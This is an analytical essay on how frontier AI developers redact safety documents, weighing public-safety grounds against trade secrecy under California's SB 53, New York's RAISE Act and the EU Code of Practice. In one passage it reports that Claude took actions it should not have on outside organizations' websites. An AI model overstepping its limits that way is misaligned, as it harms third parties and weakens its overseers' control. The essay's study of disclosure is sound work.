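# Safety Secrecy as a Cover for Commercial Confidentiality in AI Disclosures

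## What is withheld from AI safety disclosures, and why the reason given matters

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models, but remove some of the text first. One reason they give, which may well be true, is that the missing text would help someone do harm. But the same redaction can also keep a useful method from competitors or spare the company bad publicity, and people who have only the public version usually can't tell whether it does.

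A *redaction* is a marked removal of text from a published document. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed "[Appendix redacted]" in the contents of its February 2026 risk report, so readers know that an appendix was removed. An *omission* is information left out without any mark. The reason a developer gives for a redaction is its *stated ground*, and a *hazard redaction* is one whose stated ground is that publication would endanger the public.

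### The documents and their readers

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that "catastrophic" means mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, for instance from a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and other developers followed. Their frameworks differ a good deal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation group METR, xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most developers do. The purpose given in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to let society make well-informed choices about the risks, would fit all of them.

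Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report how it did in tests. System cards descend from the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2019 for describing a model's intended use and performance. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* points out that developers never present a test result alone in a system card. They compare it with a threshold, add caveats and draw a conclusion about whether the model is safe to release, so omitting information from any of these steps can make the conclusion harder for readers to assess.

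A *risk report* is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its current models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering every publicly available model and some that only staff can use. The company describes how its models might cause a catastrophe, the test evidence and the safeguards, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

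These documents are long (the August 2026 report is 186 pages), and most people who work through them do so on behalf of others. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, told readers of a technology news site that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, urged Anthropic to reverse a weakening of its commitments to pause development. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, wrote to Anthropic after a set of security incidents to ask, among much else, which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. Very few outsiders see more than the public text, as METR did for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

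Everyone else depends on what the developer chose to publish. GovAI, a research group, values the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was somewhat reassured by the August report, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't confirm that from the published text, however candid it is.

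### Information hazards and trade secrets

The standard vocabulary for dangerous truths comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper classifies these hazards partly by what spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which is enough because a competent person can fill in the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous fact that was already public.

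A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that an AI model ignores its safeguards. The exact wording is a data hazard. The general fact that the safeguards fail when a request is split into pieces is an idea hazard. If a hundred jailbreaks are already online, a system card that singles out the one that works for questions about nerve agents creates an attention hazard, even though it contains nothing new. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post mostly about the worry that AI companies hoard safety work, makes an exception for details of successful attacks on capable models already in public use, which it says should stay private.

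Bostrom deliberately defined "information hazard" broadly. That is a problem here because the definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity of harm, so almost any technical detail about a dangerous model qualifies at least slightly. His catalog also includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge, and an "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. A company that hides a blunder is therefore managing an information hazard in his sense, but a developer that cites public safety is making the much narrower claim that disclosure would hurt people outside the company.

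A *trade secret* is information that a business keeps secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. US federal law, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), sets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. And the information must derive independent economic value, actual or potential, from the fact that others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. (The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model instruction for juries, splits the same text into three elements by listing actual secrecy separately.)

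Trade secrecy excludes very little by subject matter. Hattingh lists what an AI company could claim as trade secrets, including model weights, algorithms, test procedures, research ideas, and knowledge of what does not work. Failed experiments count because a rival who learns of one saves the cost of repeating it. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability can be a trade secret, if the company guards that fact and a competitor would gain from learning it. This is awkward for safety documents, which exist mainly to report what a model can do and how it was tested.

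The law also gives a company a reason to withhold even hints of a trade secret, because under the United States Code a rival who reverse-engineers a secret or arrives at it independently has done nothing improper. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. The developer could then redact the whole procedure without breaking the rules, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good. An honest redaction can therefore still remove essential information. Whether the withheld text would change a reader's judgment of the conclusions (its *materiality*) is a separate question from whether the developer gave its true reason.

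### Four kinds of withheld passage

Suppose an invented developer publishes a risk report with four black bars in it.

One redacted passage describes a finding from a laboratory trial. Novices who had the model's help got past a step in growing a dangerous virus that novices without it could not, and the passage names the step and the technique that solved it. The report discloses that the model gave this kind of help. The technique is of no use to another AI company, so the only reason to withhold the passage is that it is hazardous.

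Another redacted paragraph describes how the developer halved the cost of its safety training by changing the order of the training data. This information seems to have only commercial value, since a competitor would pay for it but it is hard to see how a terrorist could use it.

The next passage describes which signals are used by the filter that screens conversations for weapons questions, and which are left out because they slow the product down. A rival could use this information to copy the design, and an attacker could use it to get around the filter, so the passage is both commercially valuable and hazardous. The same is probably true of much safety engineering.

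The last redaction hides an admission that a test promised in the developer's framework had not been run because the team responsible was busy with a launch. The model has since passed the test. The admission would embarrass the developer, but nobody could use it to cause harm, and a competitor would learn nothing useful from it.

Embarrassment can add to a developer's other reasons for withholding something. A jailbreak that still works, for example, is dangerous to publish and also makes the developer look careless. But developers don't always hide what embarrasses them. Anthropic's own report revealed the switched-off bioweapon filters, and its policy page still includes a 2024 admission that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Disclosures like these count in a developer's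 favor, but only for the facts it disclosed.

The reason given matters because each kind of passage should be handled differently. The virus trick should go only to a handful of trusted readers. With the training method, a regulator can weigh the public's need to know against the owner's loss, or wait until competitors have caught up and the secret is worth little. The skipped test should be in the report. If the developer labels it a hazard, only the trusted readers will see it, possibly indefinitely, because a claim of danger does not expire on its own as commercial value tends to.

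### Pretext, over-caution and mixed redactions

A *pretext* is a stated reason for withholding information that is not the actual reason. Whether a reason is a pretext depends on the developer's motive, whatever the withheld text contains. If the managers who cut the description of the weapons filter were thinking only about competitors but wrote "public safety" in the margin, the stated reason is a pretext, even though an attacker could have used the description.

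The converse case is honest over-caution, in which an employee removes harmless text in the mistaken belief that it is dangerous. An employee who has an afternoon to clear forty pages, and who expects to be blamed for a leak but not for a needless redaction, will cut too much. Governments have long had the same problem with classified papers, where it is called overclassification. An over-cautious redaction looks identical to a pretextual one, and finding that the removed text was harmless does not prove that the developer lied. A reviewer can tell whether the text was hazardous by reading it, but needs evidence about the people involved to tell why the developer removed it.

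A *mixed redaction* protects the public and also serves the developer's own interest, and a developer can truthfully state both reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on outside organizations' websites that it should not have done. Anthropic left out the organizations' names and some of the detail, explaining that it wanted to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Readers can weigh the second reason as a matter of honoring other parties' wishes, unrelated to public danger.

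Cases are harder to classify when a developer had two reasons for withholding information and mentions only safety. If the people who made the cut were really concerned about danger to the public, the stated reason is incomplete, which is a fault, but it is not a pretext. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a version of this problem involving research that improves both safety and capability. Withholding such research may be the responsible choice, since publishing it would speed up everyone's progress, but the company may also want the speed-up for itself. The people involved may not know which consideration moved them more. Anyone counting pretexts has to decide how to treat these cases, and counting every self-serving redaction as a pretext would make the total far too high.

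### Why a developer might prefer the safety label

Companies have an incentive to cite public safety when they withhold information to protect profits, because safety sounds like a better reason, particularly in a document about how responsible the company is. The incentive is stronger when the information is embarrassing, because there is no respectable reason to withhold it. Anthropic lists four reasons for which it may redact a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is expressly not exhaustive, but no company is going to add embarrassment to it. Someone determined to hide a skipped test therefore has to cite a reason that doesn't apply.

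A claim that a passage was withheld for safety is also hard to check, because it depends on a forecast of what unknown people might do. A developer can't publicly show that the passage is dangerous without revealing the danger, so it may have good reason to keep its explanation vague. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". Trade-secret claims are hard to check too, and Hattingh observes that their status often becomes certain only when someone litigates it. But a court at least has two conditions to apply, and some of the evidence lies outside the text, such as whether the company restricted access or whether a rival had already published the method.

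Stricter rules on commercial secrecy could lead developers to use safety as a pretext more often, unless somebody also reviews their safety claims. Hattingh, writing about state transparency bills as they stood in 2025, proposed that developers should not be able to withhold information as a trade secret when the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Under his proposal, they could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. That exception is sensible, but a developer who wanted to keep a valuable test method secret could claim public safety instead. Developers have less need for this pretext where the law accepts trade-secret claims without any check, as the drafts he criticized did.

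None of this is evidence that a given developer has used safety as a cover for commercial secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* sets out to catalog the bad incentives, but it guesses that mundane causes such as lack of time explain most of the safety research that companies leave unpublished. But Bostrom, who takes dangerous knowledge very seriously, adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be skeptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

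### When the hazard is real

A reviewer who starts from that skepticism can do serious damage. In 2024 Anthropic described its planned security controls only in outline, to avoid compromising its defenses. One control was to plant fake copies of model weights, the files that constitute a trained model, and monitor them to catch thieves. An outsider can judge from the outline whether this is a good idea, but revealing where the fakes are would make the trap useless. Similarly, a suspicious regulator who forces a company to publish a jailbreak that still works, or the missing step in a pathogen protocol, may give an attacker the only information he lacked.

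Wrongly publishing a passage is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a regulator can always order a hidden passage released later. Bostrom notes that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are in the public domain, while machines that synthesize DNA keep getting better and easier to obtain. Nobody can withdraw those sequences, however useful they become to an attacker. A reviewer therefore has to ask what a passage would enable in several years, with better tools, and the developer's own specialists may know more about that than anyone else involved.

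Delay also harms people. They make decisions about a model during the month in which a material passage is missing, and some of those decisions are hard to undo. Bostrom grants that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. But he also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, and a regulator who publicly disputes a specific redaction shows that adversary where to look.

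## What disclosure laws let developers redact

Developers used to publish safety documents by choice and could redact whatever they liked. California law now requires the largest developers to publish these documents and lists the reasons for which they may redact text. But each developer decides whether one of those reasons applies, and the law gives no official the right to read the original and dispute the redactions.

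### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card.

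A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Unlike the list in Anthropic's own policy, this one is exhaustive, so a developer cannot lawfully redact something merely because it is embarrassing.

The Legislature did not specify who judges whether a redaction is "necessary", so the standard may be less strict than it looks. It defined catastrophic risk in some detail (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident) but defined neither "trade secret" nor "public safety". One developer could take public safety to mean mass-casualty weapons, and another any harm to anybody. Nobody has to weigh a trade secret against what the public loses, so a developer may redact a genuine trade secret even when readers cannot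 assess the model's risk without it.

The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, but it lets a developer that claims the most serious concern explain the least. In the invented risk report with four black bars, the developer might label the virus technique "laboratory detail removed for public safety" and the skipped test "testing detail removed for public safety". Readers could not tell that only the first label was true.

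The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 has no clause letting an official demand to see it. An Attorney General who sued the company could presumably get the text through discovery, but would first need a reason to sue. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols.

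Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are not published and are exempt from public-records requests. Martinez notes in a law-review article that the right to redact covers only published documents, not these summaries. But the developer decides what goes into each summary and need not include anything it redacted from its published reports.

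The rules on published documents require developers to mark and justify redactions, but not omissions from a summary. A company that does not want to discuss a skipped test can publish a summary that never mentions it. It would still be taking a legal risk if the summary misled readers, but it would avoid the redaction rules. The rules therefore put the greatest burden on developers that write a detailed report and show where they cut it.

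The redaction rules also may not fully cover the longest documents. SB 53's redaction clause applies when a developer publishes something "to comply with this section". The law encourages fuller disclosure than it requires, so a developer could argue that most of a 186-page risk report is voluntary and that the clause does not govern that part.

### False reasons and penalties

SB 53 sets no specific penalty for an unjustified redaction, though giving a false reason for one might break its ban on misleading statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. If a company cited public safety to redact an admission that it had skipped a promised test, the Attorney General could argue that it had violated both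 rules.

The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exclusion should protect an over-cautious employee who had some basis for worrying. It would not protect a pretext, even a plausible one, because the developer would not have made the claim in good faith. The ban is harder to apply to a false label on a harmless passage. A company that claimed its cheap training method was a public danger would have lied about its reason, but perhaps not in a way that materially misled anyone about catastrophic risk.

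The Attorney General can also sue a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a document with an unnecessary redaction is arguably not compliant. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to be liable. Smaller frontier developers have the same duties when they redact, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The clause also does not list failing to keep the unredacted text as a violation.

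Proving bad faith requires evidence about the people involved, and under SB 53 that evidence is most likely to come from an employee. The act bars developers from punishing a covered employee who reports a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it happened. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. However, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the scientist who knows that a redacted passage is harmless, but probably not the lawyer or press officer who chose the label for it.

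### New York and the European Union

New York came close to giving officials the access that California's law lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes that first version, which required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit with appropriate redactions, and send it to the homeland security division.

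Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments align it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which she signed in March 2026, repeals and replaces the original article. The new redaction clause matches California's almost word for word, and the new article omits both the annual audit and the officials' right to the unredacted protocol. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027, so officials lost that right before they could use it.

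New York's amended act may still give the state access to some of what developers redact. Unlike California's law, it gives a state office broad power to make rules. The office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, which DWT describes as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. It may consider requiring "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Anyone can read the published frameworks, so this power would be of little use unless it covered unredacted copies, but the act does not make clear whether it does. Penalties are also higher than in California, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

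In the European Union, the regulator sees almost everything, but the public may see less than in California. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the European AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It also submits a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires.

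The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's major risks, how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The report must also cover anything that changes the wider risk landscape. Samwald and colleagues' examples include new architectures and training techniques that materially improve efficiency. Some of this would be very valuable to competitors, so the Code keeps the material confidential under the AI Act once the AI Office has it.

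The public gets only a summary of the full report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer may remove whatever would undermine its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", which seems to be a wider category than trade secrets. It does not have to mark or explain what it removed. Pretext in the strict sense is therefore almost impossible, because it requires a stated reason, but readers also have less evidence for judging why material was removed. The AI Office could compare the summary with the full report and notice important omissions, but the measure on public transparency does not require it to do so.

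| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation owed to the public | Character and justification of each redaction, as far as the concern permits | Same as California | None |
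| Official with a right to the full text | None | None yet, but the state office can make rules | AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |
| How long the developer keeps records | Unredacted text for five years | Unredacted text for five years | Supporting documentation for at least ten years after release |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

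### Hattingh's two proposals

Hattingh published his criticism of the state bills two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. His main complaint about process was that without a way to test redactions, the law in effect presumes they are valid. Companies then have an incentive to claim trade secrecy for anything that might qualify, including text they want to hide for less respectable reasons.

Hattingh thought the safeguards in the drafts were weak. Outside California, the bills let officials request the unredacted text but did not require them to, or specify what they could do with it. Bills in Michigan and Illinois also provided for a yearly audit covering the redaction rules among many other things. He doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade-secret claim, which takes evidence and argument.

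He worried most that a genuine trade secret can be essential to understanding a model's risks, a problem that better checking would not solve. He therefore proposed a public-interest exception, which would cover what the public needs to know about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. Legislators could add specifics where they knew them, for instance by exempting model weights from disclosure in all cases.

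His other proposal was a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who would judge them against the legal standard. In a dispute, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to tell the public what it needed to know. The developer would then publish a revised document. Legislators could decide who bears the burden of proof, whether review is compulsory, and whether an independent body should do it instead. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already has a similar procedure, under which members of the public can petition for a challenge.

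Hattingh expected the burden on companies to be small. Unless the state contested a claim, the exception would matter only when the developer itself concluded that a secret was indispensable to the public, that it could not convey the point another way, and that no other ground for redaction applied. A company that wanted to hide something could reach a different conclusion, so the exception would achieve little without the procedure. Hattingh accepted that the exception alone might make little difference to what companies redact, but still thought it more important than the procedure because it would establish early that AI trade secrets are not absolute.

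Neither proposal is in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. New York has since dropped officials' access to the unredacted text, which moves it further from the second proposal.

### Would the exception reward relabeling?

Hattingh's exception limits only trade-secret claims, so it could give a company a reason to redact a commercially valuable passage under the safety label instead. SB 53 currently gives companies no such reason, because it allows redactions under both labels on the same terms.

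How often that would work depends on the passage. It is unlikely to work for the cheap training method, because an Attorney General who read the passage would doubt that a terrorist could use it. The method may not need a new label, since the public can probably understand the model's risks without it. The virus technique is a real hazard, and the developer would label it as one under any rule. The skipped test is not a trade secret, so the exception doesn't affect it, and a developer willing to call it a hazard can already do so.

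That leaves the description of the weapons filter, which is both commercially valuable and useful to an attacker. Suppose the public needs some of it to judge whether the filter works. The exception would defeat the trade-secret claim, but the developer could truthfully reply that publication would help attackers, and the passage would stay hidden. This might be the right result. But one sentence on the filter's known gaps might have informed the public without helping anyone get around it, and the developer might have withheld the whole page for commercial reasons. If much safety engineering is like the filter, the exception would often change the stated reason for a redaction without getting any more text published.

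Hattingh's draft contest procedure would not fully close this gap. Developers would submit their redactions to the Attorney General, apparently on every ground, but the step for disputing a redaction refers only to a "claim to trade secrecy". The simplest repair would be to let the Attorney General contest any stated ground. The repair should not include a public-interest exception for real hazards, since a missing step in a pathogen protocol should stay unpublished even if voters would find it informative. Hattingh's procedure also has the developer propose a different way to inform the public, which suits hazards well. The developer could report how much a dangerous technique helped novices without describing the technique.

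Wider review has drawbacks. A state Attorney General's office is unlikely to employ virologists, and each additional reader of a hazardous passage could leak it. If the office deferred to developers on all safety claims because it could not evaluate them, developers would benefit from relabeling commercial secrets as safety secrets even under the repaired rule.

### When secrets are property

US states that want to make companies disclose trade secrets also face a constitutional problem. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets.

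Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a government assurance of secrecy. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure. As Hattingh explains, the Court found that disclosing the data covered by that assurance would be a taking, because the assurance had given Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the data would stay secret. The same disclosure rule applied to data Monsanto submitted after the new law, but that data had no such protection because the company knew the terms when it chose to submit it.

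In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further. It struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this might reduce risks to public health. Although nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients to themselves.

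Hattingh wanted the exception in the first generation of AI laws because of these cases. If states let developers redact every trade secret for ten years, developers will be able to argue, as Philip Morris did, that they invested relying on that tradition. A legislature that later wanted a public-interest exception might have to compensate developers or apply the exception only to new information. The legislature could also make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as registration or protection from liability. Some state laws already set such limits. California, for example, exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy.

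However, the constitutional obstacle applies only to information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. An admission that a team skipped a test has little or no such value, so a state could order a company to publish it without taking any property. The constitutional problem also comes from publishing a secret, which retains most of its value if the company shows it only to an official who keeps it confidential. New York's original access rule would therefore have been much easier to defend on this ground than compulsory publication.

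### xAI's challenge

The first big test of these arguments for AI concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources, its size, and whether it includes personal information. The law took effect in January 2026. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets, so a company that objects cannot redact the information and has to go to court.

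xAI, the developer of Grok, did so in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates the property argument into two claims. One is that California is appropriating the secrets outright, a claim that he believes has never succeeded for trade secrets. The other is that the law interferes with them so severely that it amounts to a taking. To decide that claim, a court weighs the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the disclosure, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

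Hattingh thinks xAI has a weak case that disclosure would damage it, because a summary can reveal that a company filters its data without revealing how. He also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy for a new kind of information in a new industry. But he grants that the public interest in training data is less obvious than the interest in food ingredients, for example, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of that interest.

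On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had pleaded its claim too generally and abstractly. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which he did not consider enough for an injunction.

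xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports xAI's worry that competitors could work out which data is worth gathering even from an incomplete list of its sources. California replies that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and the law remains in effect.

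Even if xAI wins, SB 53 should be safer from legal challenge than the training-data law because, as Hattingh points out, it serves a more urgent public interest and already exempts trade secrets. When xAI claimed secrecy in court, a judge wanted to know what the secrets were and was not satisfied with a general answer. But a developer that claims secrecy under SB 53 can give an equally general answer, and nobody is responsible for asking for a more specific one.

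### Enforcement and the federal government

There has been little time for disputes over redactions to arise under these laws. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so nobody can have paid a penalty under it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could request information from developers, demand access to their models or recall them. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and would have to challenge a redaction without having seen the redacted text. DWT's April 2026 comparison of the two state laws mentions no case about a redaction, but a lack of cases would be weak evidence that developers are redacting honestly.

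Federal policy could end the state disclosure laws early. DWT warns that President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the California and New York laws are obvious targets. The administration has also called for federal law to override state regulation of AI development.

The federal government's own arrangement is voluntary, at least on paper. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the framework amounts to a licensing system in practice. Outsiders have trouble judging this. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published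 by The Information in November 2026, reported that officials would not disclose information about it. Federal testers may learn a good deal about a model that its developer has kept from the public, but the public does not know what they look for or whether they compare their findings with what the developer published.

Outside auditors may come sooner. In September 2026 several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. An auditor with access to the unredacted documents could check the stated grounds for redactions. But Hattingh's doubts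 about auditors whom the developer selects apply here too, and a voluntary accord gives auditors no legal power to demand passages that the company wants to withhold.

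## What theory and experiments say about reading a redaction

A reader has to guess what a redaction covers. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller who knows more about the goods than the buyer withholds information. Their classic answer is that the buyer should assume the worst. That works only if silence has no innocent explanation, but an AI developer may redact information because publishing it would be dangerous.

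### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can print the number on the box, print something vague such as "at least three", or print nothing. He can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

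Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that an unlabeled box holds the average, 50. A seller with 80 apples loses money by leaving his box unlabeled, so he prints the number, and so does everyone else with more than 50. Unlabeled boxes now hold 25 apples on average. Once buyers realize this, a seller with 40 apples has a reason to label his box too, and the average falls again. In the end, only a seller with an empty box gains nothing from a label. Economists call this process *unraveling*. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven".

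Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest temptation to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, selectively gives data to a decision-maker. A seller can always get the true value by revealing everything, so he never accepts less. Buyers who understand how sellers behave are right on average, so the average price equals the average value. Since no seller gets less than the true value, none can get more either, and hiding bad news gains nothing. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

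If safety documents worked this way, a ban on lying would be enough, because developers would volunteer everything else. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free and that readers can check it. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers can be skeptical about an omission only if they know about it, and a marked redaction at least shows them that something is missing.

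Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer concludes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to a system card only if the reader knows how many tests the developer ran. A reader who knows that a card reports ten tests out of fifty should assume that the other forty went no better than the worst of the ten.

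### Do people assume the worst?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory with a simple game. One participant, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to another participant, the receiver, or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Senders could not lie, and silence had no innocent explanation, so in theory a receiver who saw no number should have guessed 1.

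In practice, senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough when a number was withheld, so senders benefited from hiding. Suppose senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s. The average hidden number is then about 1.3, so a receiver who guesses 2 guesses too high, to the senders' benefit.

Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses were closely related to their own stated beliefs. Many receivers therefore seem to have trusted too much because they believed silence was less damning than it was, not because they chose their guesses carelessly.

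But receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", and someone who repeatedly learns what senders withheld could become more skeptical. People who read AI safety documents rarely get that feedback, because redacted text usually stays redacted. In that respect they resemble the receivers who did badly, though a professional reviewer who knows a company's interests well has little in common with people guessing numbers in a laboratory. The game also can't show how people behave when silence sometimes protects the public. They might trust too much or suspect every redaction.

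### Innocent reasons for silence

Unraveling stops if disclosure is costly. Verrecchia's (2001) survey of the field, *Essays on Disclosure*, revisits his 1983 model, in which managers can reveal information about their company only at a cost. The cost he finds most compelling is that competitors learn the information too.

Suppose a label costs the apple sellers as much as 10 apples are worth. Sellers with more than 20 apples still print the number, and the rest stay silent. The silent sellers' boxes hold 10 apples on average, so buyers pay for 10. A seller with 15 apples would keep the value of only 5 after paying for a label, so he stays silent even though buyers undervalue his box. A seller with 2 apples also stays silent, and buyers pay him for 8 apples he doesn't have. Buyers pay the right price on average, but they can't tell these two sellers apart.

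If the label costs twice as much, everyone with fewer than 40 apples stays silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes that the threshold for disclosure also rises with its cost in Verrecchia's 1983 model. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news when disclosure is expensive. Models disagree about the effect of information quality. Richarson describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that managers disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts the firm more. This might suggest being warier of a redacted test score than of a redacted hunch, but Verrecchia reports that other models give the opposite result.

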